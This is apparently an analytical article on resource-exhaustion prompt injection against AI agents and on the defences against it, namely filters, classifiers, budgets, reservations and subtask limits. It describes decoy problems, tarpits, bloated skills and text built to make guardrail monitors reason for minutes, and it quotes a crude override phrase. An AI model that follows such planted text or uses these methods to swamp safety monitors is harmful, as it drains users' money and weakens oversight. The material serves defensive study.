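They tested this trap on three agents running GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 143 of 150 runs, the agent stayed in the folders until it reached the 30-round limit. Without Mantis, the same agents broke into the target in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent, model and target.

Mantis can make each round more expensive by listing thousands of folders at a time. In a separate test with GPT-4o, the researchers stopped each agent after ten rounds in the trap. The number of model calls stayed about the same as the listings grew, but the cost rose because each call had more input. The increase depended on how the agent handled its history. An agent that re-sent its recent results in full cost more to run than one that summarised them, and an agent that cut off long input was especially cheap.

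The researchers plotted these costs without listing the amounts, but the formula for retained history gives a rough estimate. If each listing takes 20,000 tokens and the agent keeps all of them, ten calls add 900,000 input tokens. On Opus 5.5, those tokens would cost $3.60 without caching or about $1.04 with it. That may not deter a well-funded intruder, and if the intruder is using a stolen API key, the key's owner pays.

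The models date from 2024, and a current agent might detect that the folders never end. Mantis can also trick the agent into giving the defender control of the intruder's machine. Pasquini and colleagues note that this raises legal and ethical concerns, and present the tarpit as the more widely usable option.

### How strong is the record?

The evidence ranges from traps in daily use to ideas that nobody is known to have tried.

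| Kind of evidence | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use | Nepenthes | Its developer reported millions of visits by bots, but no figure for what they cost |
| Content found on the web | Demands for endless text, and a link to an endless page | The surveys identified no victim |
| Laboratory demonstration | Mantis, and the hostile pull requests in GitInject | The attacks worked on systems the researchers had set up |
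| Accident | The HERMES.md billing bug | One user was charged $200.98, and Anthropic later promised refunds |
| Proposal | Hiding a billing string in a project that opposes AI | Commenters reported no actual use |

So the clearest loss to an ordinary user was an accident. None of the 43 attacks on coding agents in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* was meant to run up a bill.

The lack of a known victim is weak evidence that there are none. The surveys examined only web pages, so they could find planted text but not its effects. A victim would see only a higher bill, which might not look suspicious because the cost of a normal coding task can easily double from one run to the next. Model providers are better placed to investigate because they process the text and record each customer's usage.

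### May a project sabotage people who use AI?

Some open-source projects refuse contributions written with AI. When the OpenClaw billing reports appeared, commenters on Hacker News argued about whether such a project could fairly enforce that rule by draining the quota of anyone who opened its code in Claude Code.

One commenter thought that people who use AI on a project that has asked them not to more or less deserve it. Maintainers have a right to decide which contributions they accept, and reviewing unwanted ones takes time. But an open-source licence lets people read, use and fork the code. Another commenter objected that sabotaging people who want to fork a project goes against the spirit of open source, even if its maintainers don't want AI-assisted pull requests. A third asked about people who use AI only to understand the code, and a fourth compared the idea to DRM, technical restrictions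 on what buyers can do with their copies of films or software.

The objections are stronger because planted text can't be aimed at only some of these people. An agent reads the same README whether its user plans to submit a pull request or wants to find out how a function works. It may also read the file while working on a project that depends on this one, for a developer who has never seen the contribution policy.

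Website owners can better justify using tarpits when they target only crawlers that ignored a request to stay away, as Cloudflare tries to do. A tarpit open to every visitor can also catch an assistant that someone has asked to read a single page.

It also matters whether the string is hidden. The commenter who suggested the idea first called it "smuggling" the string into a project, but changed the word after someone objected that it blamed the wrong side. A visible warning would at least let people decide whether to open the project with an AI tool. Hiding the string also makes it a poor deterrent, because users who don't know why their quota ran out have no reason to stop sending AI-written pull requests. A project can refuse these contributions more directly by closing the pull requests, which doesn't affect people who only read the code.

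## How much does filtering the input help?

Users can't stop strangers from writing text that drains an AI tool's resources, but a harness can check or change the text before the model reads it. The simplest input filters are fixed rules that run in microseconds. The most elaborate filters use a second language model, which costs money and gives the attacker another model to overload.

### Size caps

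A size cap limits how much of a file, web page or tool return reaches the model. Enforcing it takes almost no compute, because the harness only has to count tokens. In the first worked example, an extra 125,000 tokens in one file raised the cost of a short run by $0.70. A cap of 5,000 tokens per file would have prevented nearly all of that increase.

The cap also cuts legitimate content, such as an important error on the last line of a log. Claude Code's previews limit the damage because the agent can still open the full output, but planted text can give it a reason to do so.

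An attacker can also stay under the cap. If every tool return is 5,000 tokens, a 20-call run processes 950,000 tokens of returns, which cost $3.80 on Opus 5.5 without caching or about $0.65 with it. OverThink's decoy problem is only about 330 tokens, so no practical cap would exclude it.

A cap on the whole conversation deals with the first of these problems. Zhang and colleagues replayed recordings of their six attack types against a cap of 20,000 input tokens. It stopped all six without stopping any of 1,050 harmless runs, but it took 4.7 turns on average, by which time 26% of the attack had gone through. A rule triggered by sudden growth acted after 2.3 turns and let 5% through. The cap would also be useless for many coding agents, because their first request may already contain 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions.

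### Hidden text and irrelevant files

Removing invisible characters takes just as little computation. It stops attackers from using them to pack extra tokens into a tool output that the harness limits by character count. It also removes some instructions that a human reviewer would miss. Isbarov and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used invisible characters and text-direction markers to hide instructions in the rule files of coding assistants.

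But some languages need these invisible characters. Persian uses one to separate parts of a word, and text that mixes Hebrew or Arabic with English may need direction markers. Many emoji are several symbols held together by an invisible joiner. Filtering can also interfere with code edits, because an agent that reads a cleaned copy of a file may try to replace a line that doesn't exactly match the original. A filter could remove only long runs of invisible characters, which are rare in legitimate text, but an attacker could avoid it by putting a single invisible character after each letter.

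Web pages and pull requests can also contain markup that people don't normally see, such as HTML comments. Deleting this markup removes hidden instructions and often saves tokens. On a web page, though, deleting it can remove descriptions written for screen readers, or answers that appear only when a visitor clicks on a question. The attacker can respond by moving the instructions to a visible part of the page that few people read.

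A harness can also skip whole files, as Copilot's reviewer does with logs and dependency lists. This would have stopped the README attack described at the start and the accident with generated files during code review. However, a developer tracking down a crash needs the agent to read the logs, and a reviewer that skips dependency lists won't notice a malicious dependency. If the list of skipped files is published, an attacker can also use it to choose where to hide harmful code.

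Pull-request size caps and author filters are fixed rules too, and they have the same weakness of turning away some honest contributors.

### Why expensive text can look harmless

In one small test, Zhang and colleagues had the harness remove the 400 tokens of padding that their malicious tool added to each reply. The model still completed the task, and its last request was within eight tokens of its size in a harmless run. This is the best result a filter could achieve, but the researchers already knew which text was padding, and a real filter would have to identify it.

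Many products try to filter out injected instructions with a classifier, a model trained to score how likely a text is to contain them. A small classifier takes little compute because it produces a score instead of writing an explanation. It can catch crude instructions, such as demands to ignore everything that came before. It can also raise false alarms on tutorials that quote such attacks, or on instruction files, which are supposed to contain instructions.

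Text that makes an AI tool use excessive resources can look harmless. In *SkillBloat*, the extra reports and quality checks are related to the user's task, so a detector that looks for data theft or unauthorised actions may not flag them.

The contradictory documents that Liu and colleagues tested are even harder to filter, because they are relevant to the question and contain no commands. They also need little optimisation. On Natural Questions, documents from an untrained agent raised Qwen-turbo's token consumption 1.81-fold, compared with 2.52-fold after the agent was trained. A filter that removed every document disagreeing with the others would also remove honest corrections, and sometimes the only document with the right answer. Liu and colleagues didn't test any defences.

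A classifier can miss a resource exhaustion attack even when the text contains instructions. *From Shield to Target* reports a test of a widely used classifier, based on the language model DeBERTa, on text designed to make a safety model reason for a long time. The classifier gave ordinary injected instructions a score of 1.0 but gave this text less than 0.001. The text was fluent and resembled a safety analysis, so filters that look for gibberish or forbidden phrases would probably miss it too.

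### The OverThink defence tests

Kumar and colleagues tested three commercial or open-source detectors on OverThink's decoy problem: Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard. None of them flagged it.

They then tried two defences that change the text instead of judging it. In the first, GPT-4o removed everything irrelevant to the user's question. In the second, a model paraphrased the whole text, which they hoped would break up the decoy's structure but preserve the useful information. They tested both on questions from the MuSR puzzles, using either the general template or a decoy tailored to the text.

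| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Correct answers | Answers on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% | 100% |
| None | General | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| Any of the three detectors | General | Same as with no defence | Same | Same |
| Filtering by GPT-4o | General | 3,030 | 0% | 0% |
| Filtering by GPT-4o | Tailored | 450 | 30% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 250 | 50% | 100% |
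| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 40% | 100% |

The filter did worst against the general decoy. Most of the extra reasoning remained, and none of the answers addressed the user's question, probably because GPT-4o kept the decoy and deleted the puzzle. The general template can include a claim that the rest of the text makes no sense until the reader solves the problem, which would make the problem look relevant. The user would notice such an answer, but only after paying for the extra reasoning.

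Filtering reduced the amount of reasoning with the tailored decoy to below its normal level. Kumar and colleagues had tied this decoy to facts that the model needed for its answer, so that removing the decoy would damage those facts too. They conclude that filtering lowered accuracy from 60% to 30%, although elsewhere they give the second figure as 40%.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence, however. Without a defence, the model apparently got every answer right under attack but only 60% right on the clean text, and an irrelevant puzzle is unlikely to have helped. Every figure is a multiple of 10%, which would fit a sample of only ten questions. The table also includes no test of the tailored decoy without a defence, so it doesn't show how many tokens filtering or paraphrasing saved in that case.

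Paraphrasing looks like the better of the two against the general decoy, since it removed all the extra reasoning and kept the answers on topic. It would probably do little against contradictory documents, because a good paraphrase preserves the contradiction.

### What a smaller model costs

The cost of a second model depends mainly on how much it writes. Suppose it costs $0.40 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, and it screens a 5,000-token web page before Opus 5.5 reads it.

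| What the smaller model does | Cost of the smaller model | Tokens Opus 5.5 reads | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 5,000 | $0.020 |
| Answers "safe" or "unsafe" | $0.002 | 5,000 | $0.022 |
| Writes a 500-token summary | $0.003 | 500 | $0.005 |
| Paraphrases the whole page | $0.012 | 5,000 | $0.032 |

The summary saves money even without an attack, and saves more if the page stays in the conversation for many calls, so it is the most attractive option when the user wants the gist of a page. It is a poor choice for source code, because the agent may need the exact wording of a line that the summary left out.

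Having a smaller model summarize the input first doesn't necessarily make it safe, because that model also reads the planted text and may copy a decoy or a request for the next page into its summary.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing earlier results

A harness can also filter tool returns that the model has already read, so that the user doesn't keep paying for all of that text. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling these returns:

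- **Keep:** The harness sends every earlier return again in full.
- **Delete:** It sends the latest return in full and replaces each earlier one with a short note of where it came from.
- **Compress:** It replaces earlier returns with short lists of facts. An ordinary program writes these lists by fixed rules, so there is no extra model call.

The experiment used 12 tasks, each in two versions, with one model from Groq and one from Mistral. In the repetitive version, each return repeated the facts so far and added bulk. In the other, each return contained a different record that the agent had to remember for its final answer. Running both versions of every task on both models under three policies made 144 sessions.

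| Result | Groq | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of keeping rather than deleting, repetitive version | 22.3% | 35.9% |
| Extra cost of keeping rather than compressing, repetitive version | 21.2% | 30.0% |
| Tasks completed with compression, when history was needed | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Tasks completed with deletion, when history was needed | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Keeping everything therefore raised the average cost by 21.2% to 35.9%. Deletion saved slightly more than compression, but it caused most of the 12 tasks that depended on earlier records to fail. Keeping everything completed at least 10 of these tasks with each provider, and compression did about as well.

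In the repetitive version, compression saved a median of $0.00011 per session on Groq and $0.00008 on Mistral, so ten thousand sessions would save about a dollar. Longer sessions on a more expensive model would save more, but the percentage saved might change.

With caching, it also matters when the harness shortens a return. Cutting a 5,000-token return to 500 tokens before the model first reads it saves $0.0225 in cache writes on Opus 5.5. If the harness waits until another 50,000 tokens follow that return, the provider has to write all of those to the cache again, which costs $0.25. The shorter return then saves less than a tenth of a cent on each later call.

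Fixed rules can extract facts reliably from records with a known format. Such rules would be harder to write for source code or prose, and this experiment doesn't show how well they would work there. Compression also doesn't limit the number of calls, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If the list of facts includes "more results on page two", the agent still has a reason to request them.

### When the filter becomes the target

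Some harnesses use a language model as a guardrail, which reads the conversation before each action and decides whether to allow it. A guardrail can understand context that a simple classifier would miss. But it has to read the attacker's text to judge it, and it may run dozens of times in one task.

*From Shield to Target* describes how to exploit this. The planted text looks like part of a safety assessment and raises further risks to consider. The guardrail treats analyzing them as part of its job, which it has no reason to do with an unrelated puzzle. In tests on eight models, guardrails wrote 13 to 63 times as much reasoning as usual. Six older attacks, including OverThink, increased reasoning by at most 20% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

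The researchers then tested agents as they carried out tasks. The last column shows the cost of the extra tokens in dollars at Opus 5.5's output rate, though the guardrails ran on cheaper models.

| Where the guardrail ran | Normal | Under attack | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent, average for a shopping task | 793 tokens | 31,203 tokens | $0.61 |
| Coding agent, average for one action after reading a poisoned README | 84 tokens | About 2,200 tokens | $0.04 |
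| Group of cooperating agents, most expensive single check | About 700 tokens | More than 82,000 tokens | $1.63 |

The coding agent was OpenHands, in which the same model chooses an action and rates its risk. A typical task takes 15 to 30 actions, so the extra reasoning would cost about $0.63 to $1.26 per task. The delay may be worse, as the researchers estimate that the README would increase safety-check time from about two minutes to 59 minutes per task. They base this on an average of 25.9 times the normal reasoning, but their summary of the results counts only three tasks for the README. They didn't test the guardrails in Claude Code or Codex because the vendors don't show the guardrails' output.

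Agents that share a guardrail can also slow each other down. The slowest check took over 12 minutes. In one arrangement of agents, a single poisoned document cut the group's output by 23% while harmless jobs waited for the guardrail.

A time limit stops the waste, but the harness then has to allow or block the action without a safety verdict. The researchers tried both options on the shopping site with a 30-second limit. When the harness allowed actions after a timeout, the agent completed six of ten tasks, but in one of them it submitted payment details without a safety check. When the harness blocked actions after a timeout, it stopped 34 of 55, and the agent completed only three tasks, compared with five without an attack.

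The researchers argue that a more capable guardrail would not solve the problem because it follows the planted structure more faithfully. Their results are mixed on this point. On the shopping site, the attack made GPT-4o-mini 27.6 times slower but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only 6.9 times slower.

Guardrails that write very little seem safer. One for desktop agents, trained to give short verdicts, normally used 504 tokens across three checks. The researchers raised this to 9,284, but only by forcing the model to continue past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who can only plant text can't do. A classifier that returns only a score is safer still, because its work depends on the length of the input, which a size cap limits.

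### When screening pays for itself

Screening saves money only if the cost per item is lower than:

(attack rate × detection rate × loss avoided) − (honest share × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

The attack rate is the share of items that are malicious, and the honest share is the rest. These studies don't report prices for screening or false-alarm rates on honest text, so this example assumes that screening costs $0.002 per item, as in the "safe" or "unsafe" case above, catches half of the attacks, and flags 1% of honest items. It also assumes that a developer who earns $100 an hour spends a minute checking each false alarm, which costs $1.67.

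The table shows how common attacks would have to be for screening to break even. It uses the losses caused by OverThink's decoy on one page, a hostile pull request from the GitHub tests, and the meditation-log skill from *SkillBloat*.

| Attack | Loss avoided | Break-even attack rate, no false alarms | Break-even attack rate, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy on a web page | $0.13 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 4 |
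| Hostile pull request | $1.11 | 1 in 280 | 1 in 31 |
| Malicious skill, one task | $5.20 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 140 |

False alarms cost 1.7 cents per harmless item on average, about eight times as much as the screening itself. A harness could save the developer's time by silently dropping every flagged item, but then the agent would sometimes work without information it needed.

Attacks on ordinary web pages are probably far too rare to justify screening them just to save money. The largest survey found planted instructions on about one page in 124,000, and most of those wouldn't have cost much. Even if each had caused a $5.20 loss, screening would save about $0.00002 per page, a hundredth of what the screening costs. A project that someone is targeting would face a much higher rate of attacks.

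The detection rate can also be zero, as it was for the three detectors that Kumar and colleagues tested on OverThink. Such a detector saves no resources against that attack, however common the attack becomes, although it may still be worth running to prevent password theft.

Screening makes the most financial sense for text that an agent will use many times. A user can check a skill once, when installing it. If the malicious skill in the table ran on 100 tasks, it would cost $520, and screening would pay for itself if one skill in 14,000 were malicious, even after accounting for false alarms. Instruction files are similar, because the agent loads them in every session and they change much less often than the code around them.

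## How much do rate limits and budgets help?

A limit on use counts what the agent consumes and stops it at a set threshold. It doesn't depend on recognising text that will use excessive resources, which filters often fail to do, as the last section showed. Limits work against every attack described so far that makes an AI tool process more text, but they only take effect after some of the loss has occurred, and they can also stop legitimate work.

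### Why counting requests isn't enough

The oldest kind of rate limit caps how many requests a customer can send in a period. That works when requests cost about the same, but a single request to an agent can start a run of almost any length. For the meditation-log task from *SkillBloat*, a limit of ten requests an hour would allow spending of $2.10 an hour with the original skill and $54.10 with the malicious one.

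Counting the harness's calls to the model is somewhat better, because it limits loops. In the first worked example, a call cost less than six cents on average, and at that average 60 calls would cost about $3.40. But a call that fills Opus 5.5's context window and produces 16,384 output tokens costs $4.33, so 60 such calls would cost $260.

OWASP's 2025 list recommended limiting requests from a single source, along with user quotas, timeouts and a cap on queued actions. According to a summary by the security company Invicti, the 2026 edition adds cost controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop an individual agent.

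### How a token bucket works

A token bucket is a common way to limit a rate without blocking short bursts. The name is older than language models, and its "tokens" are permits to do something, so it is less confusing to think of the bucket as holding dollars. The bucket starts full and refills at a steady rate until it is full again. Each piece of work takes out what it costs, and if there isn't enough left, the work has to wait. The most that anyone can spend in a period is:

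size of the bucket + (refill rate × length of the period)

Suppose a small project pays for automated reviews from a $10 bucket that refills at $0.50 an hour. On an ordinary day it gets five pull requests, which cost $1.25 each to review, and the bucket covers them easily. If 20 arrive in one afternoon, the first eight get an immediate review and the others wait.

Earlier, a flood of hostile pull requests cost an owner $133 over eight hours. This bucket would limit the loss over the same eight hours to $14, enough for 12 hostile reviews. But if nobody blocked the attacker for 30 days, the loss could reach $370. A bucket only slows the spending, so the owner needs a separate cap to limit the total.

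### Caps from one call to a whole organisation

A cap can apply to a single model call or to an organisation's total usage. Each broader cap catches attacks that get past the narrower ones.

| Cap on | What it limits | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| One call | A very long reply, or a decoy problem that causes a lot of reasoning | Many ordinary-sized calls |
| One run | An agent that loops or keeps requesting the next page | Many separate runs |
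| One user | A malicious skill that affects all of a developer's projects | A small loss for each of many users |
| One repository | A poisoned instruction file, or a flood of pull requests | Attacks spread over many repositories |
| The organisation | The total | Nothing more, but everyone has to stop at once |

The instruction file from an earlier example added $0.50 to each session and $50 a day across 20 developers. The increase per session is too small to trigger a cap of $5 per run, and $2.50 a day per developer looks like normal variation. Only a cap or an alert based on the repository's total spending would reflect the combined loss.

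A cap on total tokens still allows a wide range of costs, because output on Opus 5.5 costs 100 times as much per token as cached input. A cap in dollars avoids this, but the harness needs current prices to enforce it.

### Why the harness has to reserve the money first

A harness could add up the cost after every call and stop once the total passes the budget. If the budget is $1 and the run has cost $0.95 so far, the harness allows another call. If that call costs the $4.33 maximum, the run costs $5.28 in total.

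To keep within the budget, the harness has to assume the worst before each call. It calculates the most the call could cost, from the length of the input and the output cap, and makes the call only if:

money spent + money reserved for unfinished calls + maximum cost of this call ≤ budget

When the call ends, the harness records the real cost and releases the rest of the reservation.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their users' budgets, taken from public bug reports in 21 software projects. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. The cases show that the problem recurs, but not how common it is, because Khan searched for projects with such reports. In the wider collection of 110 reports, which includes requests for missing budget features, the most common mechanism was an agent that kept retrying. Most of the existing remedies Khan describes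 detect overspending only after the user has paid for the call.

In one of Khan's tests with a tight spending cap on Claude Sonnet 4, the unprotected baseline overspent in all 30 runs, while a library that reserved money before spending it never did. A four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates did equally well for a single agent. So the protection came from reserving the money, which doesn't need complicated software.

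Agents that start other agents are harder to control. If $1 is left and two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, both may decide they can afford an $0.80 call, and together they spend $1.60. When Khan reproduced this mistake, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. A counter with a lock, which makes the second agent wait until the first has reserved its money, prevented overspending every time. With Khan's own library, a program in which two agents share one budget this way won't compile.

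*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, separates checking a budget from reserving part of it. The preliminary check rejects a call that can't fit within the budget but sets nothing aside, while a reservation holds the maximum the call could use until the call is settled. The system also charges each call to every process above the agent that made it, so an agent can't escape its budget by starting a helper. If a connection fails and nobody can tell how much the call used, the system charges the full reservation.

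### What reservations cost, and where they fail

The maximum is usually far more than the real cost. The last call in the first worked example had 40,000 input tokens and cost $0.052. A cautious harness would have reserved $0.53 for it, enough to cover an expired cache and a reply of 16,384 tokens. With $0.50 left in the budget, it would have blocked the call, even though the call needed only a tenth of that amount. Lowering the output cap to 4,000 tokens would reduce the reservation to $0.28 but might cut off a long answer.

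Khan found that simple estimates reserved four to six times the actual cost. Counting the input with the provider's own tokenizer brought the estimates close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds to each call. The harness releases the unused money afterwards, but a company that pays in advance has to keep more in its account.

The worst-case calculations above can also be wrong, because they assume that the output cap covers the model's reasoning. According to Khan, some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the cap doesn't limit, and first guesses at how much to reserve for it have been off by a factor of ten. This gap is serious because a decoy problem works by increasing that reasoning. For such models, Khan recommends using the provider's reasoning-effort setting as the main control and the reservation as a backup. Any such budget also relies on the provider's account of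 what the user consumed.

### Four controls on a running agent

A budget stops an attack only when the money is nearly gone. Zhang and colleagues combined a spending limit with three controls that can act sooner. All four run in the harness, before it sends the next call, and they tested three sets of limits:

| Control | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt size, per session | 20,000 tokens | 50,000 | 200,000 |
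| Prompt size, per turn | 8,000 tokens | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Context growth since the last call | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth relative to the first prompt | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Tool-using turns in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cumulative spend | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The relative growth rule applies only when the prompt has grown by more than 2,000 tokens. Without this minimum, a session that began with a ten-word question would trigger the rule as soon as a tool returned a paragraph.

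The researchers replayed recordings of 41 attacks against the controls, and all three sets of limits stopped every one. The growth rule contributed the most. Without it, the controls acted at turns four to six instead of turns two and three on five of the six types of attack, and 4 to 15 times as much of the attack got through.

Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so they are easier to stop than real ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore also wrote seven sequences, most of them designed to evade particular limits. One added 9,999 tokens per turn, just under the moderate growth limit. It reached the prompt-size limit on the third turn, after costing $0.103. With all the controls on, none of the seven cost more than $0.105.

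They then put the controls into running agents. The controls stopped 23 of 25 live attack sessions before the next call. In the other two, the model provider had already rejected the request as too large. With a separate agent on Mistral, the controls blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 harmless tasks finish, though each harmless task had only four steps.

This design adds up costs after each call, so a run can exceed the spending limit by the price of one call. On Opus 5.5, one call could cost a lot more than the limit. The other controls limit that cost. Under the relaxed settings, a prompt can't exceed 100,000 tokens, so with a 16,384-token output cap the last call would cost at most $0.83. A run that had already spent $0.49 would therefore end at no more than $1.32.

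### When the controls stop honest work

The moderate growth rule gave false alarms in only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, but those runs had at most eight turns. The moderate limit of five tool-using turns in a row interrupted all 60 longer harmless workflows, which needed 8 to 12 steps.

Zhang and colleagues fixed this by enforcing the limit on turns only when the conversation was also growing suspiciously. That removed all 60 interruptions the rule had caused and still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The $0.10 spending limit then stopped seven of the workflows.

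The researchers also tried releasing money in stages. An agent started with $0.10, and its limit rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 once the harness confirmed that it had reached certain milestones. The agent's own claims of progress didn't count. Agents on this schedule completed 22 of 24 tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10. Nine of the fixed-limit runs stopped with nine of the ten milestones done. The fixed limit saved only about $0.32 across all 24 tasks, and agents completed nine fewer of them. But the staged schedule also allowed more money, so a fixed limit of $0.16, which the researchers didn't test, might have worked just as well.

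A coding agent would need much higher limits. In the attack-free run from the first worked example, the first call cost $0.11, which is above the moderate limit, and the second prompt exceeded the moderate size limit. The run would have fit within the relaxed settings, but it was a small task. Real coding runs vary so much in length that a limit high enough for the longest legitimate runs would still allow a costly attack on a short one.

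### How common are such controls?

Zhang and colleagues also looked for safeguards in public MCP tool servers and related connection software. They chose repositories at random from a collection of 3,830 and read the full code of 95. Seventeen had a safeguard the researchers could verify, most often a limit on repeated calls or request rates. One repository limited cost, and none had all four types of control.

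Some of these controls don't belong in a tool server, which has no access to the user's budget or the whole conversation, so the finding is less serious than it sounds. When the researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit, they were told that limiting what goes back to the model is the job of the host application (the harness). The audit didn't sample harnesses and couldn't detect limits that an operator sets outside the code. It does show that users shouldn't expect the server to limit their bill.

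### Bounded Autonomy: a budget for each subtask

The staged budget depends on the harness detecting when the agent has made progress. Chen and colleagues build their whole system, Bounded Autonomy, around that idea.

Before the agent starts, the harness loads a fixed plan that divides the task into subtasks. For a shop's customer service agent, these could be finding an order, changing it and issuing a refund. Each subtask has a list of permitted tools and a completion condition. The harness checks that condition in the business's own records, so a malicious tool can't unlock the next subtask by returning the word "completed". The agent can change its approach within a subtask, but it can't add new subtasks. When a subtask ends, the harness replaces the conversation with a short list of facts, so padding from an early tool return doesn't stay in the prompt until the end of the task.

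Each subtask gets a token budget once. To set it, the researchers recorded how much honest runs needed and took a figure near the top of the range:

budget = 1.02 × the larger of (estimated need, maximum size of the first call)

An estimate of an agent's token needs has to include the tokens reserved before each call. Suppose the first call uses 10,000 tokens, and the second has 12,000 tokens of input and may write up to 16,000. The agent needs a total budget of 38,000 tokens for the second call to start, even if that call writes only 500. An agent doesn't get a new budget by retrying, restarting or being renamed.

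A gateway handles every call to a model or tool, including the harness's own calls, which an attacker could otherwise use to get around the budget. For each call, the gateway reserves the most it could use from the budget, makes the call, records the actual use, and checks the result before passing it to the agent. The gateway also checks for repeated errors and identical calls that achieve nothing.

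If a subtask runs out of tokens or looks stuck, the agent may get another attempt, using tokens from a recovery pool that all subtasks share. The pool holds a tenth of the run's total token limit. A run can have up to three recovery attempts, and a successful one doesn't refill the pool. Without these limits, an attacker could keep obtaining more tokens by causing repeated failures. The harness starts each attempt with a fresh conversation built from facts it has verified, leaving out material it has withheld or isolated.

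### What the subtask budgets achieved

The comparison agent had the same plan of subtasks but none of the budgets or checks. These are the results with Qwen3.8-Flash, at the highest level of each attack:

| What the tools returned | Tokens per task, comparison agent | Tokens per task, Bounded Autonomy | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Up to four additions of 128 KiB | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
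| One addition of 512 KiB | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

Bounded Autonomy did best against the single huge tool return, saving about 700,000 tokens per task. Those tokens would cost between $0.14 and $2.81 on Opus 5.5, depending on caching. It saved only 11,100 tokens against false timeouts, worth at most about four cents.

Without an attack, the system barely changed token use, which rose by 0.2% with Qwen and fell by 1.4% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The share of tasks completed stayed at 76% with Qwen and rose from 83% to 86% with DeepSeek. These figures don't include the practice runs needed to set the budgets or the work of writing a plan and a completion check for each type of task.

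The least encouraging result came from the repeated 128 KiB additions, which reduced success from 57% to 43%. The defence saved tokens there by leaving tasks unfinished that the comparison agent would have completed. When Chen and colleagues turned recovery off, the agent completed only 21% to 31% of tasks under attack, compared with 55% to 64% with it on. If a budget simply ends the run, an attacker can easily make the run fail by using up the budget.

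### Would this work for coding?

Chen and colleagues tested customer service and similar tasks, where a database can confirm that an airline booking has changed. Some coding work resembles this. An agent that updates one dependency follows a known series of steps, and the project's tests give a clear result. An automated review also has fixed stages, but the harness can check only that a comment was posted, not whether the agent looked hard enough for bugs.

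When an agent is asked to find out why a program is slow, it learns what the subtasks are as it goes, so a plan fixed in advance would either leave some out or be too general to limit much. Many useful tasks, such as explaining an unfamiliar repository, have no condition that a program can check.

The attacker may also control the evidence that the harness checks. In customer service, the harness checks records that the attacker can't change, but in a repository, the tests are shared content. Someone who can change them can make them fail however good the agent's work is. A team could keep a separate set of trusted tests, but those wouldn't cover a feature that doesn't exist yet.

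Finally, an honest budget is harder to estimate, because the cost of the same coding task can vary so much from run to run.

A less strict version might still be useful. The harness could give an agent $1 to investigate a bug, $2 to change the code and $1 to test it, and ask the developer before moving money between these steps. An agent that read a poisoned log file during the investigation then couldn't spend the repair money on it without the developer's approval. None of these studies tested this adaptation.

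### A cap protects the money and exposes the work

A spending cap limits how much money a team can lose, but an attacker can deliberately use up the budget. Suppose a project allows $20 a day for automated reviews, and each review costs $1.11. Eighteen hostile pull requests would use up the money, and nobody could get a review for the rest of the day. If each review runs for four minutes and they run one at a time, this would take 72 minutes.

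The project can reduce this problem by giving outsiders a separate budget. The table compares a single $20 budget with one that reserves $15 for trusted contributors, whose reviews cost $1.25 each.

| | One $20 budget | $5 for outsiders, $15 for trusted contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile reviews that fit in the budget | 18 | 4 |
| Most that outsiders can cost in a day | $20 | $5 |
| Reviews left for trusted contributors | 0 | 12 |
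| Reviews left for honest outsiders | 0 | 0 |

Honest outsiders still lose their automated reviews during an attack, but a maintainer can read their changes or approve a review by hand. The author filter that blocked hostile pull requests in the GitHub tests in effect gives outsiders a budget of zero. A small allowance for each outside account would stop any one account from using the whole budget, but the shared limit would still be necessary because an attacker can open more accounts.

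The project should charge each review to a budget based on who wrote the text. If a maintainer requests a review of a stranger's pull request and it is charged to the trusted budget, the stranger can drain that budget too.

Separate budgets help less when a trusted developer's own agent reads a poisoned README, because the whole run counts against the developer's budget. A cap on each run is more useful in that case. If the developer has $30 a day and no run can spend more than $5 without permission, a run that reads a bad repository can spend only a sixth of the day's budget before the developer gets a chance to look at what the agent was doing.

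A tool that reaches its budget doesn't have to stop completely. OWASP recommends that overloaded systems keep some functions running. An AI code reviewer could switch to a cheaper model or review each pull request once instead of after every push. The cheaper mode also needs a limit, or an attacker can keep running up costs.

### Alerts and hard stops in current tools

Unlike an alert, a hard stop prevents further spending without waiting for someone to act. If the eight-hour flood of pull requests begins at midnight and the maintainer doesn't see the alert until eight in the morning, the loss is still $133.

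The next table shows what happens in several current tools when usage reaches the limit. The first three rows come from the vendors' documentation and the others from Khan's survey of cost controls.

| Tool | What has a limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a team plan | Each member's use over five hours and over a week | Hard stop, unless the company has turned on usage credits |
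| GitHub Copilot | The company's budget for credits | Hard stop for reviews and other features that use credits |
| Codex on a subscription | Use in a period | Hard stop until the limit resets or the user buys credits |
| OpenAI's API | Output tokens in one call | Hard stop for that call only |
| Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models | Spending in a session | Hard stop, if the customer sets up an automatic action |
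| AgentGuard, an add-on for agents | Total spending | Hard stop after a call has crossed the limit |
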